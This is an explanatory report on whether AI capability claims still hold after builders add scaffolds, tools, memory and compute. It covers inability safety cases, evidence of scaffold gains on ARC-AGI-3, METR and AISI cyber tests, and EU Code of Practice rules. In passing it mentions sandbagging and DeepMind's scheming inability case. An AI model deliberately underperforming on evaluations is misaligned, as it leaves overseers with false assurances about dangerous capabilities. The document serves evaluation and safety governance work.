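# Who must re-test an AI model's capabilities once it is built into an agent

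## What a capability claim covers and when it stops holding

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Based on these tests, a company may state that its model can't do such a thing well enough to matter. A capability claim is a statement like this, backed by tests, about what a model can or cannot do under stated conditions, such as the software around it, the tools it may use and how much computation it may use. When other companies build products on the model, they change these conditions, and it isn't obvious who must then check whether the claim is still true.

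In an invented example, a provider (a company that develops a model and places it on the market) releases a general-purpose language model. An agent builder (a "downstream provider" in EU law) buys access to the model and turns it into a security-testing agent, which looks for weaknesses in a customer's network so the customer can fix them. A regional water and electricity utility buys and runs the agent. The utility is the deployer, meaning that it uses the agent under its own authority. It decides what the agent may access, such as only the office network or also the machines that control the pumps.

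The builder mostly adds a scaffold (also called a "harness"), the software that prompts the model, keeps its memory, runs its tools and loops its steps. On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. The scaffold sends it a goal and a description of the network, and the model's output contains a command. The scaffold runs the command, pastes the result into the next prompt and repeats the process, perhaps several hundred times. In this case the builder has also given the model tool access, meaning it can call outside functions to execute code and use a browser. A memory file carries notes from one session to the next. The builder doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so they are the same ones the provider tested.

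The agent may still manage things that the model didn't manage in the provider's tests. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker with technical skills could build an agent around a model, and that the agent could be more capable than the same attacker typing into a chat window. They therefore want evaluators to test the agent separately. Good evaluators try to get ahead of builders and attackers by using prompting, scaffolding, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on the task) to bring out the most a model can do in a test. This is called elicitation. A test score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and the tested conditions are the only set-ups for which anyone has evidence.

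Safety engineers in older industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and engineers are meant to keep them up to date until the plant closes. Frontier AI fits this tradition badly. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They contrast it with the "upstream" safety that developers of large models practise, which is concerned with what a model might do beyond any specific application. A provider's capability claim is upstream, so it doesn't assess the model's use with the utility's pumps.

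### Inability and reliability

The provider and the builder in this case make different kinds of claims. The builder tells the utility that its agent will find, say, nine out of ten known weaknesses without crashing anything. This is a reliability claim, meaning that the system does something dependably. The provider has claimed that its model can't carry out a serious attack on a utility. This is an inability claim, meaning that the model can't do something, or can't do it well enough to matter.

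A better scaffold tends to support the builder's claim that its agent can find weaknesses and undermine the provider's claim that the model cannot carry out attacks. The builder has a commercial reason to measure and improve how well its agent finds weaknesses, but none to check whether the same improvements have made it good at attacks. Security testing is an extreme case because the two skills are nearly the same. The utility will probably notice eventually if the agent misses half the weaknesses, but nobody will notice that the provider's claim is false until somebody tries the attack, in a test or for real.

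A developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous ability, because the model only has to perform it, but showing that the ability is absent is harder (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, *Safety Cases*, 2024). Careful prompting sometimes raises performance a great deal, so a model that fails a test may still have the ability. More advanced systems might also deliberately do badly on the test, which is called sandbagging.

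So inability claims are the ones that need re-testing. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, explicit or implicit, to assure the safety of their systems at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that capabilities will eventually cross the thresholds, after which developers can no longer rely on inability and will have to argue that nobody will put those capabilities to unacceptable use.

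Re-testing would probably be more necessary if a developer argued for safety on grounds other than inability. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the types of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument the robber is an infant, in a control argument he is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument he is not inclined to steal. The control argument fails if the robber leaves jail, whereas an infant is harmless anywhere. Similarly, a developer that argues from control relies on particular monitors and restrictions, and a builder can alter or drop some of those as well. Scaffolds can also undermine an inability argument by giving the model new capabilities.

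### The premises, and which of them a new scaffold breaks

An inability argument has five premises. In the running example they look like this:

1. The harm requires capability X. Goemans and colleagues describe a harm by an attacker, a method and a target. Their worked example is a "technical non-expert" (a data analyst or engineer, say, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend) whom the model raises to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years in the profession. The method is finding and exploiting weaknesses and the target is critical national infrastructure, which includes energy and water.
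2. The tests stand in for X. Nobody wants to try the model on a real waterworks, so evaluators use proxy tasks, typically capture-the-flag exercises in which the system has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string.
3. Elicitation was strong enough, so that a low score reflects a weak model and not a weak effort by the testers.
4. The best score lies below the danger level by a safety margin.
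5. Use stays within the tested conditions, or close enough to them for the margin to absorb the difference.

For the last of these, Clymer and colleagues require the model to keep failing the proxy tasks throughout the "deployment window", the period that the safety case covers, even as it learns or people modify it. They also require the red team, the people who play the attacker, to be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers at finding ways to do harm.

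A new scaffold weakens the elicitation premise first. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not discover the best scaffold for any given task, so the provider's score reflects only the best scaffold its testers thought of. The builder may have spent a year working solely on a scaffold for that task. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting gap "prosaic underelicitation" to distinguish it from sandbagging.

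Their standard for how hard evaluators must try depends on the attacker. A modest effort may be enough for an unsophisticated one, while a well-funded state calls for the best methods available. This is sensible as long as each attacker has to build his own tools. But once the builder's agent is on sale, a disgruntled engineer at the utility can get a professional scaffold without writing any of it. If the provider put only as much effort into elicitation as that engineer could have managed alone, its tests don't account for the help the agent gives him.

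Fine-tuning helps close the gap. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, in which testers train the model on correct demonstrations of the task, as the best available check. If the model still fails, they count the failure as strong evidence that it cannot do the task, but only with the strategies that the demonstrations contain. An agent with a browser and a long memory may succeed with a strategy that no demonstrator used, for instance by trying hundreds of small things and recording which ones worked.

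The premise that the tests stand in for X is weaker than it looks, for a related reason. Many capture-the-flag exercises are short and self-contained, whereas a real intrusion takes weeks, and a model without memory would lose track of what it had done. Adding memory removes the obstacle that kept the model harmless, but may hardly change its score on short exercises. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own template, which is that adding up scores on separate tasks may not represent what a system can do in the world, because skills interact.

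Even the premise that a harm requires a particular capability can stop being true. Suppose the provider reasoned that an attack requires the model to write working exploit code. If the builder then connects the agent to a library of ready-made exploits, as a security tester reasonably might, the model only has to choose the right one. The tool supplies part of the capability, so the provider tested for a skill the attacker no longer needs.

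A builder who adds an untested scaffold has left the tested conditions. Whether this matters depends on the margin, which some arithmetic helps to judge.

### The claim in symbols

Let *s* be a package of scaffold, tools and computing budget, and let *p(M, s)* be the success rate of model *M* on the proxy tasks when it runs inside that package. Let *S* be the set of packages that the claim covers and *t* the success rate that the provider regards as dangerous. The inability claim is then:

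for every *s* in *S*, *p(M, s)* < *t*

A single package in *S* that scores *t* or higher refutes the claim. Evaluators never test all of *S*, so they run a few packages and record the best score, *b*. The safety margin is *m* = *t* − *b*, and the claim is true as long as no package in *S* beats the best tested one by *m* or more. Elicitation aims to bring *b* close to the true maximum over *S*, and the margin must exceed the remaining gap.

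Suppose that cybersecurity apprentices working without AI solve 40% of the tasks, and the provider takes this as the danger level, *t*. The provider's testers try several scaffolds, and the model solves 22% with the best one, which leaves a margin of 18 points. With the builder's scaffold, the model solves 32%. The claim still holds because this gain of 10 points is within the margin. A rival builder's scaffold brings the same model to 47%, a gain of 25 points, so the claim fails.

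| Scaffold | Success rate | Distance below 40% | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's best | 22% | 18 points | holds |
| First builder's | 32% | 8 points | holds |
| Rival builder's | 47% | none (7 points above) | fails |

The two products' descriptions may not show which is which, since both might list code execution, a browser and memory. Gains from scaffolding vary too much between models and tasks for anyone to predict them from a feature list, so somebody has to run the tests.

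The 32% result also reduces the next builder's margin to 8 points. If the provider's documentation still lists 22%, that builder will assume the margin is 18 points.

Scores are also estimates. With fifty tasks and one attempt at each, a measured score of 32% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way, which extends past the threshold. With five hundred tasks, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way and no longer reaches the threshold. Part of any margin therefore has to cover this sampling error, which leaves less to cover the effect of new scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as true or false, although developers will hold them with varying confidence.

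To establish a margin, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a model on easier versions of the dangerous task, so that developers can see how difficult a version it can manage. They think an inability argument needs a large margin to be conservative, because later scaffolds are so hard to rule out. Goemans and colleagues rely on "sufficiently conservative" thresholds for the same purpose, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own margin rule. Neither paper gives a number. That seems right, since 18 points might be ample for one kind of task and useless for another, but it also means that readers learn very little from being told only that a model "has a margin".

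The harder dispute is over *S*. Whether the provider's claim was false when the rival's scaffold reaches 47% depends on what the claim covered. Clymer and colleagues require inability to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the developer has published the model and removed every restriction. Goemans and colleagues define a realistic setting by the "practical and typical" enhancements people may use with the system, such as scaffolding and internet access. On either definition, a commercial agent with a browser belongs in *S*, so the provider's claim was false from the day of release, though nobody knew it.

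A cautious provider could instead define *S* narrowly, as its own chat interface with no code execution and sessions of under an hour. The 47% would not contradict its claim then, but the claim would not cover what the utility bought either. A narrow claim is honest if the provider publishes the limits, but it can't justify a release that lets builders exceed them, and the provider made the claim to justify the release.

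### How the car industry divides the checking

Carmakers buy parts from suppliers who don't know which car the parts will go into. The procedure for this is in ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (ISO, 2018, second edition). The standard's term for such a part is a "safety element out of context", which can be a microcontroller or generic software that a supplier develops for safety-related systems without knowing the final system.

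ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German association of electrical and electronics manufacturers, describes the steps for software. The supplier has to guess the context in which its part will be used. In a safety manual, it records the safety requirements it assumes the part must meet and the "assumptions of use", which are conditions the buyer must fulfil. It bases its safety case for the part on both. The buyer, called the integrator, then works out what its own vehicle requires, compares this with what the supplier assumed, and makes sure that the assumptions of use hold. If the vehicle's requirements or use don't match the supplier's assumptions, the part is unsuitable or the integrator has to add its own safety measures. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* likewise makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all the assumptions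 of use.

Almost all of this logic also applies to AI models. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, write such an arrangement as a contract consisting of assumptions about the component's environment and guarantees about its behaviour that hold if the assumptions do. For the provider's model, the assumption is that *s* lies in *S*, and the guarantee is that *p(M, s)* stays below *t*. The provider might state in a safety manual that the 40% claim assumes no memory between sessions, no exploit library, and at most a certain amount of computation per task. A builder whose agent has memory would then know that it must either remove the memory or get somebody to test the agent with it.

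Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that frontier AI developers do not currently supply component safety cases, which are safety cases for a model that a customer could include in its own safety case. They tried to use the closest available substitute, Google DeepMind's case that its models were unable to do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of their own). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined that case's logic and evidence. Barrett and colleagues invented a robotics company that wanted to write product code with an agent based on one of these models, Gemini 2.5, and spent twelve weeks playing the company's safety experts and decision-makers.

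The borrowed case didn't fit the robotics company's situation. Google DeepMind had made its claim for internal use at Google, where it could assume its own oversight of the model, and the robotics company didn't have that oversight. The reviewers took the threshold for "severe harm" to be more than $1 billion, a hundred times the $10 million that the company was prepared to lose. The team restricted the agent to product development, designed extra controls and postponed the deployment decision, deciding only to invest in more controls and evidence. This was role-play with one imaginary company, and Google DeepMind hadn't offered its case as a component, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often such mismatches happen. It illustrates that a builder can find a mismatch by reading the case before running any tests, provided that the developer has written down its assumptions.

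The car comparison is of limited use because the problem isn't solved for cars either. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) lists the distribution of safety work along the supply chain as one of the challenges in applying the standard. Šljivo and colleagues, writing about the standard's first edition, found no guidance in it on how to validate the assumptions systematically. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook the work that falls to them.

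A car part also has a limited number of ways to interact with the rest of the vehicle. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between salad and soup. You can pick the tomato out of a salad, but an AI product is more like soup, because the model, prompts, memory and tools blend and the effect may come from the combination. If that's right, the agent may still do something that nobody would have predicted from a list of assumptions, even if the list is complete and accurate.

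The largest difference is that a brake controller's supplier guarantees what the part will do, while a model provider guarantees what its model won't enable. An integrator who ignores the brake controller's manual gets a worse car, but some of the model provider's customers want its guarantee to fail. An attacker who builds his own scaffold doesn't check the assumptions of use. Stating those assumptions and having the integrator check them can therefore work for the builder and the utility, who want to stay out of trouble, but it can't replace the provider's own testing against people who want to misuse the model.

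### Who tests, who pays and who answers

Suppose the utility bought the rival's agent, which reaches 47%, and one of the utility's engineers uses it to break into the neighbouring water company's systems. People will ask who was responsible for re-testing, but that question has three meanings that people tend to confuse.

Who should have run the tests depends mostly on access and skill. The provider has the proxy tasks, the human baselines and the ability to fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards. The builder has the scaffold, which may be a trade secret. The utility knows its own network and what the agent can reach there. Neumann and Singh note that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. A proper test of the agent therefore needs contributions from at least two companies, or an outside laboratory that both trust. *Assurance Cases as Foundation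 Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends a written assurance case partly because it lets a reviewer check whether the manufacturer has considered the actual usage and whether the supplier has considered how the manufacturer will build the part in.

Whoever should pay for re-testing need not run the tests, since a builder could pay the provider or a laboratory to do it. The cost depends on which evidence has to be collected again. Experiments with human subjects are expensive, as Goemans and colleagues say, but how well apprentices do without AI doesn't depend on the scaffold, so the 40% figure can stay the same. If the old tasks are still good proxies, re-testing means running the same automated suite inside the new scaffold. If memory or an exploit library has made them bad proxies, somebody has to design new tasks and perhaps recruit new apprentices to calibrate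 them, which costs much more.

Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) reviewed the terms of use of the major developers of general-purpose AI and found no legally enforceable assurances for downstream companies. Under terms like those, a builder that relied on a provider's claim that a model lacked a capability did so at its own risk, at least in its dealings with the provider.

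A rule that makes "the builder" responsible could mean that the builder must run tests it doesn't have the access to run, that it must pay someone who has that access to run them, or only that it must compensate victims afterwards. A duty to compensate will lead to some testing by builders with a lot to lose, but very little by a small company that would just go bankrupt, even though such a company can write a scaffold as good as anyone's.

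## How much scaffolds and tools change test results

Re-testing is worth paying for only if a new scaffold can change a model's score by more than a point or two. Several groups have run the same model in different scaffolds and reported differences ranging from nothing measurable to 80 points. Most of them used puzzles, mathematics or ordinary software work, and none set out to check a provider's claim that its model is unable to do something dangerous. Their results are therefore better evidence of how far scores can move than of how often such a claim would be wrong.

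### The same model in two harnesses

The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the AI's efficiency with that of people who played the games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, both on games that the foundation keeps off the internet.

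The harnesses differ in what information they keep from one request to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the Provider Adapter replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI designed both features, and neither changes the model's weights.

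ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with its own provider's features, and ARC Prize will report both scores from now on. This is a sensible way to compare companies, but 62.7% would be the wrong number to support a claim that a model can't do something, since a builder or an attacker will use whatever memory features the provider sells.

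Astra's two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter (96.7%) beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, without saying that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Using that harness for both models reduces the 92-point gap between them by about 37 points.

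In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It had also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI was measuring its own product and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way.

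ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to fight and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which is also what an agent builder's customers get. It doesn't compare these results with those of its human testers, who had no code interpreter.

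### What builders have added

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built for the previous benchmark in the series. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates start from a text version of the puzzle and some from a picture, while others are programs that transform the grid. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each run reads all the candidates' reasoning side by side and picks two answers. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

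ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that Land hadn't seen, and it scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.2 alone, at the highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6%. The system therefore scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 and cost about twenty times as much. Land's abstract also compares the system with "standalone" Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but his results table attributes that score to a refinement scaffold by the company Poetiq, so the comparison lacks a score for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

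Choosing among the candidates was much of the difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, most candidates give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote fails. On the public puzzles, judging the candidates' full reasoning solved seven more test items than voting did, for 13% of the total cost. Other additions made results worse, such as prescribing a template for the reasoning or having a model revise its answer repeatedly. Land built the system in a few months, with AI tools helping him write the code. He expects its advantage over the best single model to shrink as models improve, and by the time he published, newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost.

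Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician shows a larger gain on harder problems. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that splits a problem among parallel agents, which search the literature, write and run code, and draft proofs for reviewer agents to criticise. The system was tested on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, typed in the problems itself and kept them from the developers. Excluding two public samples, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

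The builder here was also the provider, but it used ordinary commercial Gemini models without special training, so another company could have built something similar. The comparison somewhat overstates the scaffold's effect, because Epoch AI's usual harness caps the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), while the co-mathematician had no cap and up to 48 hours per problem. Some of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system. The 29 points are therefore the combined effect of better organisation, more computation and an extra component, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

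### Where a better scaffold hardly helped

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such a gain and didn't find one. Its main measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Sceptics had suggested that METR underrated the models by testing them with plain scaffolds, given how much work companies put into commercial coding agents.

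METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial scaffolds with two of METR's own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several propose the next action and others rate the proposals. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the commercial scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

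Some of this may be due to the setting. Companies design these products for a user who checks in occasionally. METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help. METR concedes that its versions of the two products were rough, and that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex than GPT-5 did. METR doubts that the time horizon would more than double, but a safety margin would still have to be large to cover a doubling.

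This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results. METR's scaffolds already had a working loop, suitable tools and millions of tokens per task, so the commercial products could add little. The Standard harness, however, lacked a kind of memory that OpenAI had trained its models to use.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found something in between. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the easier level, GPT-5.5's scores in its best and worst scaffolds were 4 points apart. On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7's were 28 points apart, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and the simplest scaffold had somewhat different tools from the other two, so the 28-point gap isn't due only to how the scaffolds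 organise the work.

Some of the predictions Starace registered in advance failed. He expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but the strongest of Anthropic's models gained the most on the harder level. He also expected a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting to do best on tasks with files, but it didn't.

### Larger test budgets

A builder can leave the scaffold unchanged and let the agent run for longer. To measure the effect, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran six models in one deliberately simple scaffold and raised the token budget well beyond what published tests normally allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

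| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
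| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varies widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already allow large budgets there. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget about 600 times larger barely improved scores.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 when the testers told it whether each answer was right. An ordinary user can't give the model that feedback, but some tasks provide it automatically. In programming, for example, the model can run its code to see whether it works.

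Models do much better on cyber tasks when they have larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, and all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, and that models solved some tasks only with the largest budget. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. AISI couldn't separate the effect of its scaffold from that of the models, and it cautions that results may differ in other fields. It also warns that a model that looks too weak to be dangerous at an ordinary budget may cross a danger threshold at a larger one. In a separate test of simulated network attacks, AISI expected that more computation than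 it had used would improve the results further.

A larger budget can improve an agent's attacks without improving its defence. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra budget improved results unevenly on an offensive security benchmark and brought no meaningful gain on a defensive one, where agents often used it for more searches after they had already missed the decisive clue. The builder in the running example might therefore try a larger budget on defensive work, see no improvement and conclude that the agent's capabilities haven't changed, even though it has become better at attacks.

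Differences in cost also make scaffold comparisons harder to interpret. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds around Codex on ARC-AGI-3 and finds that those with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra computation may have produced the better scores, but better play can also raise costs, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to use tokens on.

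### Compute-equivalent gain

The idea that cheap additions can matter as much as expensive training predates these agents. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. This let them compare improvements across unrelated tests, where ten points on one may mean more than ten points on another. If a model trained with computation *C* does as well with a tool or scaffold as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

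Their clearest example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. Matching that improvement without tools would therefore have taken more than 20 times Toolformer's original training computation, while teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1%. This doesn't make Toolformer as good as GPT-3 in general, since a calculator doesn't help a model write an essay.

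Toolformer also needed further training, which the builder in the running example doesn't do. The case closest to that builder's is an agent scaffold for a programming benchmark, which had a gain of more than 10 and cost about 80 times as much to run. For two other scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues had too little data to calculate a gain. They took their numbers from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains they could calculate were above 5, and they suggested adding a "safety buffer".

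The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) simplifies this for policymakers, saying that 16 such methods generally require less than 1% of the original training computation and improve a system about as much as five times more training would. Later measurements make a single figure like this hard to use. In a 2025 result from Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. METR then found no significant gain from better-known scaffolds on newer models, while ARC Prize found a 37-point gain on an even newer model.

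Newer models may absorb some of what scaffolds do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which "student" models learned to reproduce, without the scaffold, what a "teacher" did with one. Students of the same size as their teachers performed worse, but larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. According to the paper, the gap arises because a scaffold can carry out a search over many steps, which (on a standard assumption in complexity theory) is more than the model alone can compute in a short chain of reasoning. Scaffolds may still matter for later generations, because builders will put them around the larger models as well.

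### When gains are large, and whether a provider can foresee them

Gains were large on long tasks where the plain set-up made the model forget what it had learned, as in ARC-AGI-3. They were also large where a system could try many approaches and check them or choose between them, as with Land's system and the co-mathematician. They were small where the original scaffold was already competent and had plenty of tokens. The HealthBench results suggest that gains are also small where success depends on whether the model already knows the answer, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one medical benchmark and a simple scaffold.

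These results may not carry over to dangerous tasks. Scaffolds should help a lot with breaking into a network, because it is a long task with plenty of feedback, and AISI's budget results are consistent with that. None of these comparisons tested help with a biological weapon. Scaffolds can also exploit quirks of a test. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on questions about what other people believe. The scaffolds that improved its results most had the regular structure of those questions built in, and ordinary code did some of the solving. That part of the gain would probably vanish on other tasks. But a builder who specialises in one kind of work legitimately designs scaffolds this way, because the customer's tasks have a regular structure too.

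Providers could have foreseen most of the methods. OpenAI was already selling retained reasoning and compaction, and Google built the co-mathematician itself. OpenAI could even have built most of Land's system, since 21 of the 29 candidates and all three judges came from GPT-5.2, but it probably wouldn't have tested its model together with two competitors' models. The size of the gain is much harder to predict, as Starace's failed predictions show. A provider can reasonably be expected to test with long memory, many attempts, some form of checking and a generous budget. It can't test task-specific parts that a builder hasn't written yet, such as the library of exploits in the running example.

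## Worst-case testing by the model provider

A provider that can foresee most of what builders will do could test for it in advance. In worst-case testing, the provider runs the model with the strongest tools and scaffolds, and the fewest safeguards, that a capable user or attacker could plausibly have. If this works, a later scaffold falls within the tested conditions, or close enough that the safety margin covers the difference, and nobody has to test the model again. In the notation of the inability claim, the provider makes *S* wide enough to include commercial agents.

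The EU has turned this idea into rules in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. At the time, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had voiced support, while Meta had said it wouldn't sign.

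The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on dangerous capabilities. That part applies only to models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one. The experts who led the drafting assumed this would cover about 5 to 15 companies. These models must always be assessed for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The attack on a utility in the running example falls under cyberattacks.

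### How hard the provider must test

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating a model, for example by adapting its scaffold, tools and computing budget or by fine-tuning it. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation that relevant misuse actors could achieve. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by testing it with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

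The relevant misuse actors depend on the risk scenarios, which the provider writes itself. The appendix doesn't specify whether a scenario with a lone disgruntled engineer must account for a commercial agent he could buy. But the scenarios must be "appropriate", and a provider would struggle to defend a scenario that leaves out products already on sale.

Expected use depends on integrations, meaning the AI systems that people build the model into. The provider must consider integrations that are "planned or considered for the model". It must also consider those already in use for similar models, if it knows of them and can't exclude a similar use of its own model. Similar models can include other companies' models. For example, if the provider knows that the builder already sells its security agent with a competing provider's model, it must test its new model with an equivalent scaffold before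 release. It doesn't need the builder's code for this.

Under this standard, a provider could not claim that a model is unable to do a task based on a score from a harness that lacks the memory features the provider sells to customers. ARC Prize's Standard harness lacked those features when it was used to test GPT-6 Astra.

Measure 4.1 adds the safety margin, which must allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. The Code gives no number and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk. It mentions one useful kind of evidence, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

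In the earlier example, where the danger level was 40%, the rival builder's scaffold added 25 points to the provider's best result. If the provider adopts a margin of that size, its next model has to score below 15% in its tests. The first model, which scored 22%, would have failed, and the provider would have had to justify the release by its safeguards instead. A provider can use experience to set its margin only if it finds out how well builders' agents perform.

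The chapter's glossary treats versions of a model "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. This makes it difficult for the provider to object that its claim was about the model and not about an agent with a browser. A risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. The glossary doesn't specify whether a builder's version counts as much as the provider's own, but it defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors".

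### When somebody adds a tool after release

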